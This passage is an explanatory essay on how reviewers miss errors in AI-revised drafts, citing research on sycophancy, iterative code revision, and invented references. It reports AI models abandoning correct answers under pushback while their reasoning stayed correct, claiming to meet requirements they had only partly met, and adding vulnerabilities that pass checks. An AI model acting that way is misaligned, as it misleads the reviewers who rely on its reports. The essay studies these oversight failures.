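Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues described it as a general property of assistants trained with RLHF and traced it partly to the human ratings used in training. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

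*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower figures for a bare challenge, with "Are you sure?" changing 4 to 11% of answers. When the user instead asserted something false, models changed 13 to 27.5% of their initially correct judgments to wrong ones. The FlipFlop experiment used different models and questions, so the gap between its 46% and the newer 11% is not a reliable measure of progress.

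Users can also push back more than once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who never conceded and brought a new argument in every message, for up to 25 turns. Each of the 100 opening questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. A second model judged whether the AI had given way, defined as stating the false claim in its own voice without conditions.

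The published rates include the 2 to 8 questions that each commercial model got wrong in its first reply. Excluding those questions gives the share of initially correct positions that the models abandoned.

| Model | Abandoned within 5 turns | Abandoned within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% |

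The first column is more relevant to an approval loop, because five turns contain at most four objections. A real reviewer is probably easier for a model to resist than the simulated user, which chose from 23 types of fallacy, adapted to each reply and could not be persuaded. When Tang, Wei and colleagues used fixed scripts on DeepSeek's model, the published five-turn rate fell from 50% to 20%. The models also resisted more in a second set of conversations, where the user defended a stereotype. Tang, Wei and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them to defend a correct fact against someone who keeps disputing it.

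The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer, which a reviewer who reads only the reply would not see. Among turns where reasoning was available, this happened in 83% of the cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and in half of those for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's model held out until turn 12. In its reasoning, it then described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models under pressure most often fail this way, with correct reasoning from the first turn to the last and a wrong final answer.

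### When pushback corrects a wrong answer

Changing an answer can also improve it. *Not One Belief* (2026) found little improvement from challenges without content, which made correct answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. Asking the question again did not correct them either.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that the effect of pushback depends heavily on the model. They replayed a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback, then compared the model's new answer with the one it gave when the pushback was left out. In an arithmetic test, six models had to follow a small program through several rounds and say whether a number ended up above a threshold.

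Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pushback by recalculating. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed numerical work, while under most of the polite forms of pushback, 70 to 91% did. Most of the recalculated answers were right. When the user mildly disputed the answer, the model abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Counting only changed answers would make both models look easily swayed, even though pushback mostly harmed Haiku and mostly helped the other model.

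The phrasing of a reviewer's objection also matters, but its effect differs by model. Huang and Zhang tested this on moral questions, measuring only whether the answer moved. A fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5 mini by 38 points and a mild challenge shifted it by only 5, whereas Haiku moved 13 points under the opinion and 22 under the challenge. Across ten models, how far an opinion moved a model barely predicted how far a challenge would. Models also changed their answers much more readily on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts.

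Arithmetic errors are relatively easy for a model to correct because it can redo the sum, but it can't work out how many under-18s live in a city by reasoning alone. Without access to the population register, the model has only its first answer and the officer's word, and the officer may well know the city better.

### When the reviewer is right

If the reviewer's belief is true, a reviser who defers to it removes an error. Whether deferring does more good than harm therefore depends on who is right when the two disagree.

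In this example, a reviewer has an opinion on each of 100 factual points in a draft. We assume that the draft's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, that the reviewer objects wherever the draft contradicts their opinion, and that the reviser always complies. The table shows how many points change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong.

| Draft right at first | Reviewer right | Errors removed | Errors created | Draft right at the end |
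|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 27 | 7 | 90 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 95 | 80 | 4 | 19 | 80 |

If the reviser accepts every correction, the draft ends up exactly as accurate as the reviewer. Its accuracy improves greatly when an expert corrects a poor draft, but drops greatly when the draft was more accurate than the reviewer. In the last row, the reviewer is right on four points in five, but 19 of the 23 corrections that look useful make the draft worse.

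In the last row, revision still helps if the reviser is at least 4.75 times as likely to give in when the draft is wrong as when it is right. Sonnet 4.6 showed that kind of selectivity on arithmetic, but Haiku did not.

Real reviewers probably do better than the table suggests, because they tend to object where they feel sure, and people are usually right more often when they feel sure. The transport officer may be right about everything to do with buses, even if wrong about the population. But as drafts become more accurate, the reviewer will be wrong in a growing share of the remaining disagreements, unless they also become more selective about when to object.

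### Experts who know that the advice came from an AI

People might compensate by being stricter with work they know comes from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and read that either a colleague or an algorithm had given that grade. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for the others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

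Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it had the AI label. Their grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 under the human label. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widened the gap to 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the averages were 1.81 with the AI label and 1.93 with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

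The source label affected teachers less than the grade itself. Whichever source the label named, teachers on average stayed well short of the fair grade, even though they had the answer key. The experiment therefore shows reluctance to overrule an error that teachers could see. Real drafts rarely come with an answer key, and the experiment doesn't show how the label affects the search for hidden errors.

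Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to teachers seeing the algorithm as competent. That explanation is shaky because the teachers gave these impressions after they had graded, and they rated human graders as more able in both conditions.

Other experts do overrule AI too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In an approval loop, a reviewer with this habit would catch more of the AI's errors but also object to more of its correct statements.

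The radiologists made a second mistake that affects the first route. They treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, so they gave too much weight to agreement between the two. The officer could do the same with the 40,000 figure. If the officer's memory and the AI's draft both come from the same old newspaper article, their agreement adds no evidence, but the officer will feel that a second source has confirmed the figure.

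## Errors where the reviewer does not look or does not mind

The memo's invented ministry evaluation survived because the officer never opened the references. This is a simpler reason than the one for the population figure, since the officer had no mistaken belief about the evaluation and could have searched for it.

Three things have to happen before a reviewer objects to an error. The reviewer has to inspect the part of the draft that contains it, recognise that something is wrong, and mind enough to say so. The detection probability is the product of these chances:

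d = P(inspects) × P(recognises, after inspecting) × P(objects, after recognising).

If any one of them is near zero, so is d, and the error is a blind spot for that reviewer.

| Case | Example from the memo | What would raise d |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer does not mind | The officer notices that the memo gives no yearly cost, and assumes the finance department will work it out | Asking someone who needs the cost, or making a cost estimate a requirement |
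| The reviewer does not look | The ministry evaluation does not exist, and the officer never opens the references | Looking up the reference, or running a program that does |
| The reviewer cannot observe it | The AI system miscalculated another city's passenger gain from records the officer has no access to | Access to the records and the calculation, or a check by someone who has it |

All three look the same in a record of the loop, because the reviewer makes no comment. But telling the officer to read more carefully won't add the missing cost, because the officer has already noticed that it's missing. And a councillor can't check the passenger figures without the records, however much they care about them.

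### How unmentioned qualities get worse

An error that nobody mentions may stay in the draft. Revision can also make the neglected parts of a draft worse, if improving what the reviewer mentions uses up something the other parts need. The memo has to fit on one page, so a longer and friendlier opening may push out a sentence about the scheme's risks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled this problem mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and they all share a limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. An AI system is scored on only some of the attributes, and it raises that score until it can't go any higher.

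While any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can still raise the score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resource on one that the score includes. So if the system settles at all, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. The table shows one possible path, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

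| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does what its designers want, because revenue and engagement start too low. After the second row, each gain in the score is smaller than the loss in true value that comes with it. The last step raises the score by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86.

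The minimum of zero limits the loss here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can eventually fall below any level if a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

An approval loop usually stops long before any such limit, and many corrections don't compete for anything. For example, fixing the misspelling "ridreship" takes no space from the cost estimate. The model is therefore most relevant where qualities compete for something limited, such as space on a page, running time or the reviser's effort.

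It also suggests two remedies. The first is to forbid the system from changing anything the score leaves out. This prevents the loss, but in the example it would also prevent the early improvement from 16 to 20, because revenue and engagement can grow only if the other two shrink.

The second remedy is to let the person change the score at regular intervals, as a reviewer's new comments change the target in each round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing, makes small changes between checks, and always works on the attributes where a small increase currently adds the most value. In the example, the designers should stop the system when all four attributes reach 5.

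However, the person in the model sees the whole state of the world before choosing. A designer who sees only revenue and engagement has no reason to stop at 5. Working in rounds can protect a quality that the reviewer forgot to mention in the first request, but only if the reviewer looks at that quality.

### Security when the request is for something else

Security is a good place to look for this effect, because a program can do everything its user asks and still be easy to attack. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten programs that experts and automatic tools had judged free of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). For each of four kinds of request, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised every program ten times with no person involved between rounds.

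In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with 24 programs. They ran a scanner, which searches code for known patterns of weakness, and counted how often a program ended with more warnings than it started with. The table shows both sets of results for GPT-4o.

| Request | Vulnerabilities (Shukla and colleagues) | Programs with more warnings after ten rounds (Chen and colleagues) |
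|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| "Improve this code", with no details | 67 | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 | 28.6% |

Some of the damage came from a direct trade-off like the one in the model. When Shukla and colleagues asked for faster memory management, the first revision removed the bounds checks, which take time to run but stop a program from writing outside its own memory.

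But feature requests also make programs larger, and new code can contain new flaws even if the requests don't draw attention away from security. Vulnerability counts rose with the complexity of the code, so neglect of security can't explain the whole difference between 158 and 38 vulnerabilities. Even in rounds that asked for better security, GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own faulty versions, and only 27% of these rounds produced a net improvement.

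The experiment used only ten programs and GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It also deliberately left out human review. It most closely resembles real use in which the user asks for one feature after another and never considers security.

Chen and colleagues tested three other models and counted only serious warnings. With GPT-5 Nano, 10.5% of programs ended with more of these warnings, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, which include minor warnings. Stronger models have appeared since.

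One remedy is to reject any revision that adds a scanner warning. When Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 Nano, no program ended with more serious warnings. But a second model that reviewed the code found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. The difference may be due to chance, but the scanner clearly hadn't solved the problem.

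In one example, a user asked the AI to "simplify the code", and it deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner found nothing suspicious in the remaining code. A fuller system, which listed such safeguards in advance and rejected revisions that removed them, reduced the share with more hidden problems to 2.1%. This system puts the first remedy in the model into practice by protecting particular qualities that the request doesn't mention.

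Current coding agents still introduce vulnerabilities. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave leading agents the same tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was. The agents copied insecure patterns into their new code, and prompting could reduce this but didn't prevent it. When asked to review their own code, the agents often recognised the vulnerabilities. A user who knows nothing about security could therefore catch some of them by asking the agent for a review.

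Agents also put flaws in places where users have little reason to look. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 41 cases in which an agent added a vulnerability to code that then passed its checks. Some of the vulnerabilities were in configuration files and build scripts that the agents wrote in addition to the requested program.

Users show little sign of objecting more to offset the extra risk of agent-written code. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both. The data don't show how many of these objections concerned security, and a scanner warning isn't always a real vulnerability.

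### Code that nobody reads

In 2009, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius classified the defects found in industrial and student code reviews. About three quarters made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what the program visibly did, and the rest were functional defects. This doesn't prove that reviewers are better at spotting the first kind, since the code may have contained more of them. But people can't find them by running the program, so they are likely to survive if people stop reading code.

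In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation*, Sun, Wen and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people build interactive charts by describing what they wanted to an AI tool. The participants rarely read the code. They ran it and tested the chart by looking at it and clicking on it. Some looked at the code when the AI kept failing or changed several files at once.

Half of the participants were experienced with the charting library and half were novices. The experts could have understood the code they didn't read, so for them this was inattention. Most of the novices lacked the knowledge to review the code, which made it closer to something they could not observe. Advice to read the code would therefore help mainly the experts.

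Sun and colleagues describe two recurring problems but don't give a rate for either. The AI sometimes broke a constraint from an earlier request while satisfying the latest one, and this kind of damage can also affect parts of a document that nobody asked to change. When one request contained several requirements, the AI often met only some of them but reported that it had met them all.

The first is especially awkward for an approval loop because a user who asked for blue bars in round two, and saw them, has no obvious reason to check the colour again in round five. P(inspects) for that requirement has fallen since round two, so the old approval is now weak evidence about the current version.

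In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to code quality when the instructions don't ask for it. Agents based on 15 models worked on 36 programming problems in stages, extending their own code each time. The standard instruction was only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software the code needed. In 77% of the runs, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in functions that were already complicated. The share of redundant or duplicated lines grew in 75.5% of the runs.

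Explicit instructions about quality at the start made the first version cleaner, but later versions deteriorated just as fast as without them. Nobody reviewed the code between stages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the deterioration a reviewer could have prevented.

### References that nobody opens

An invented reference is one of the easiest errors to expose, since anyone can search for the title. If one survives review, that suggests the reviewers did not look at all.

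Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers to real publications. Because some references always fail to match for ordinary reasons, such as unusual formatting, they counted only the increase over the rate before AI writing tools became common. Extrapolating from data up to August, they estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

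They also followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers that authors post before journal review) to their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references found in the preprints. If reviewers caused every removal, the chance that such an error was detected and repaired at some point in the process was about 15%. The true figure may be lower, because authors also change their reference lists for other reasons.

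Errors can survive review by several experts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper had three to five reviewers. If every reviewer leaves the references for somebody else to check, adding another reviewer of the same kind helps little.

A separate audit of medical papers found the same upward trend. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 articles. At that point publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

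The two counts differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, the archive the medical audit also used. They inferred their total from the rise in unmatched titles, while the audit counted references individually identified as fabricated. Both methods show a sharp increase from mid-2024, but the true number is very uncertain.

Automatic checks would catch many invented references, but a program that rejected every unmatched reference would also remove many real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found that most suspicious references had mismatched details or other ordinary irregularities and were not invented.

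Invented material has also reached court filings and government reports. Zhao and colleagues have no count for either, but they expect such errors to be more common there than in science, and less likely to be corrected, because science has unusually good indexes.

A compulsory approval step won't necessarily make people look. CoSLR, an AI system for writing literature reviews, stops at several checkpoints until the user approves its work, but a single confirmation is enough to pass each one. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) found that after trying the system for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 users reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking. The researchers didn't observe whether these users skipped any checks. They suggest that important checkpoints could require users to open a cited source.

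### Whether a flaw the reviewer accepts is an error

One might object that a flaw the reviewer doesn't mind isn't an error, because revision is meant to give the reviewer what they want, and outsiders shouldn't add their own requirements.

A reviewer is sometimes right not to mind an error. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a short program to rename their holiday photos. They know the code is repetitive, but it affects only them and they plan to delete it afterwards. Orlanski and colleagues' measure would still count the repetition against the program. A security warning may also not matter in a program that only its owner can reach. Counts of such flaws therefore overstate the harm, but none of these studies measures by how much.

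The objection fails when an error harms people other than the reviewer, because their interests still count even if the reviewer approves the draft. A shop owner who wants a faster checkout page may not care how it stores card numbers, but the customers would. The officer may be content to leave out the yearly cost of free bus travel, but the councillors then have to vote on the scheme without that figure.

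It also fails when the reviewer would mind if they knew more. Most authors who never open their references would be unhappy to learn that one of those references doesn't exist. No reviewer is fully informed, so a practical test is to tell them about the flaw and its likely consequences and ask whether they would still approve. The owner of the photo program might change their mind if they later decide to keep the program and add features for years.

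A reviewer can't have accepted a flaw they couldn't see, so the objection doesn't apply to such flaws. If they chose not to look, they accepted the risk of errors without knowing which ones. That can be a sensible choice for a private note, but the officer made it on behalf of a council that didn't know the references were unchecked.

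## Errors that look right on inspection

The officer did read the memo's sentence about the six cities. Even an officer who had no opinion on free fares and cared about getting the argument right could read it five times and approve it, because it is clear, gives a specific number of cities, and has a conclusion that seems to follow.

This reviewer inspects the passage and would object to a flaw if they noticed it, but P(recognises) is low because the error isn't visible in the words. The officer first has to suspect that the list leaves some cities out, then find evidence, such as cities that tried free youth fares and dropped them. If a search finds two, neither of which gained passengers, the officer still has to see that this undermines the memo's claim, and could instead dismiss both schemes as badly run.

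### A program that ignored refunds

These steps are easier to observe in programming, where a test either exposes an error or doesn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers code from an AI agent. The code sometimes contained a silent defect, which is an error that produces no visible sign of failure, such as a failed test.

One task was to calculate each member's total from a list of charges. The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version also ignored refunds. The table uses made-up amounts to show what different tests would reveal.

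| What the tester enters | Correct total | Faulty program's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Charges of 50 and 45, a cancelled charge of 30 and a refund of 20 | 75 | 95 |

Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, since the task mentions cancellations, but the program handles those correctly. A full refund exposes the defect at once, because a member who got all their money back should not owe 50. The longer list exposes it only to a tester who works out that the total should be 75, because 95 looks just as reasonable.

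### Where the checking broke down

The experiment had 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each completed six tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent for explanations or changes. They moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the code. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

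Dissanayake and colleagues studied something close to a complete approval loop, with one known error in the draft, and traced how far each case got. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, so 61% survived.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
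| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.

Almost all participants did some checking, but they most often failed at deciding what to check. In 23 cases their extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what for. In five more cases they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. Another five participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant, and four recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

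Some participants relied on the agent to guess the edge cases (unusual inputs that a program may treat wrongly). One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases. That can work, but the user then needs to know which cases the agent covered. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capitalization, so they tested this themselves and the program failed.

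These counts give rough values for the detection probability d and the repair probability r. If we include the two defects fixed without a targeted check, participants noticed 32 of 71 defects, so d was about 0.45 over a whole task. They fixed 28 of those 32, so r was about 0.88. Both are averages over very different people and defects, so using them in the survival formula would repeat the mistake Tierney criticised in proofreading.

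### Confidence in missed errors

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left the defect in place. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. So if the officer tells a councillor "I'm confident in this memo", the councillor learns little about whether an error of this kind remains.

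Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. The ratings were much less useful for comparing people, because those who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably check more than others.

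Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62% of their time on the successful tasks not typing, compared with 43% on the others, which would fit with reading and thinking. The team also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the successful tasks from the unsuccessful ones.

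### What changed the detection rate

The average of 39% fixed hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes when one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
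| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Almost everyone missed the same defect, a comparison that used "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than". Participants may have missed it partly because it looked familiar. The faulty line would be correct in a common version of this programming exercise, where periods that touch count as overlapping. A dozen people per task is too few to measure success rates precisely, but confidence clearly didn't track them. Participants were about as confident on the task where one in twelve succeeded as on most of the others.

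Programming skill helped somewhat. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and one said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Participants did extra checking in just over nine in ten cases in both rounds, but they did it better in the second. In the first round, evidence of the defect turned up in 15 of 36 cases, and participants recognised the defect in 11 of those. In the second, evidence turned up in 20 of 35 cases, and they recognised the defect in 19. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice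 could explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure had a less certain effect. Overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects, whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and three more successes would have raised the rate from 9% to 36%. If the effect is real, reviewers in approval loops would be less likely to catch silent defects in later drafts, because the early rounds remove the visible errors and the later drafts then look like a run of successes.

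The stakes were low, and one participant said they would have checked more on serious work. But the programs were also short, and a real user often has far more code to review, no complete list of requirements, and no warning that the tests are basic.

### Mistakes that models made on their own

Dissanayake and colleagues designed their defects, which may differ from the errors that models make. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes that two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, made when writing assertions. Assertions are single-line statements of what must be true of a program's output. A computer can check them whenever the program runs, so some researchers have proposed that people review them instead of the whole program.

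Eighty-six Python programmers each judged whether ten assertions were correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. At these rates, if half the assertions were incorrect before review, about 41% of the accepted ones would still be incorrect.

The largest gap concerned a program that takes two lists and returns the values they share, in order and without repeats. The incorrect assertion goes through the first list and keeps each value that also appears in the second list and occurs exactly once in the program's result. It then requires the result to match what it kept. The "exactly once" condition seems to remove repeats, but it counts occurrences in the result, so a shared value that appears twice in the first list can be kept twice.

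Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The program correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and so rejects the correct result. Only 10% of participants identified this assertion as incorrect, while 92% recognised that another assertion about the same program was correct. The faulty assertion passes both examples in the program's description because neither has a repeated value in its first list.

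Ten more programmers talked through five assertions each while they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, they had worked through an example that it would get wrong. This is the method best suited to exposing these errors, but in 14 of those 18 cases they were using it to confirm a suspicion they already had. Intuition was a poor substitute, since 7 of the 12 judgments that relied on it were wrong.

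Adding a plain-English comment to an assertion didn't significantly improve people's judgments either, even when the comment was accurate. Comments that left out part of what the assertion did led to worse judgments than accurate ones, yet they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. An AI system's summary of its latest revision is a similar kind of explanation, and it too can make a reviewer feel that they understand a change without helping them judge it.

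Participants didn't approve everything, and correct work sometimes looked wrong to them. For a program that matches brackets, 82% identified the incorrect assertion, but only 18% recognised the correct one.

### Errors in medical papers

People miss errors in human writing too, even when everything they need is on the page. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The study report had 39, none of them planted.

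A table in one paper showed patients' oxygen uptake falling from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute but gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The paper also referred to 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Anyone who thought to do the arithmetic could have found either error.

On average, readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most noticeable one. The best reader found 26, so a determined search could find many of the errors. Readers also found two that Cole and colleagues had missed in their lengthy analysis.

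Inattention explains part of this result. Only 30% of readers said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had instead compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions, even though their instructions were to look for discrepancies. But even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies on average.

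Professional reviewers find more, at least when the errors are serious. In a test published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal BMJ and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

A larger BMJ study shows that reviewers catch some types of error more often than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

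Medical reviewers learn to ask how a trial assigned its patients, so they start with the right guess about what could be wrong, which probably explains much of the difference. General training in reviewing helped only slightly, and the publishing organisation ASAPbio notes in its summary of the BMJ trial that the improvement had disappeared six months later. However, the trained reviewers became more likely to recommend rejection.

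Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who had reviewed a test paper for the BMJ, objected that such studies count the errors reviewers report rather than all the errors they notice. Greenhalgh wrote that many reviewers would "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to their jobs, and the journal never asked them for a fuller list.

Reviewers may stop listing errors once they find a fatal flaw, which is a good reason to distrust the averages, but this applies mainly to reviewers who rejected the paper. Over 60% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject, even though the second group had much less reason to stop early. The gap is partly due to selection, because noticing biased randomisation is itself a reason to reject a paper. The same selection occurs when a draft is revised until the reviewer approves it.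 A reviewer who notices a serious error asks for another revision, so approval tends to come from a reviewer who missed it.

### What makes an error plausible

An error is harder to notice when it fits its surroundings. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It depends on the wrong name being close in meaning to the right one, and people easily notice the error when "Moses" is replaced with "Nixon".

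The memo's invented evaluation is hard to spot for the same reason. A transport ministry might well have evaluated free fares in 2021, whereas the officer would have questioned an evaluation by the fisheries ministry. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, so their errors will often fit the context.

Revision can make an error harder to spot by changing other details to match it. When the reviser changed the number of under-18s to 40,000, it also changed the number of travel cards, which removed the only discrepancy on the page that might have exposed the mistake. People often miss discrepancies, as Cole's readers show, but once the numbers agree, even a careful reader has to look outside the memo to find the error.

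Confident wording also hides errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers, and people were less likely to identify factual errors in the more assertive ones. Training on human ratings may encourage such wording, but ordinary editing can produce it too. If the officer asks for a firmer recommendation, the reviser may delete "the available evidence suggests" and turn the weak inference about the six cities into a plain statement.

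Finally, an error looks right if it passes the test a reviewer is most likely to try. The billing program gave correct totals for ordinary charges, and the faulty assertion passed both supplied examples. An officer who checks the claim about the six cities will find that each did gain passengers, and will then be more confident in a conclusion that those gains do not support.

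## How reviewers decide that they have checked enough

The officer approved the third version of the memo with three errors still in it. A writer can usually tell when a memo is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know how many errors it contains or what they look like. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, makes this point in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Reviewers therefore have to rely on some other sign to decide when to stop.

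In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. Simon thought people do this because they lack the time and information to compare every option and find the best one. They also lower their standard when acceptable options are hard to find. The passing score for ACE's judge is 4 in every round, but an officer might accept a clumsy paragraph in round six that they would have sent back in round two.

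### What each stopping rule leaves behind

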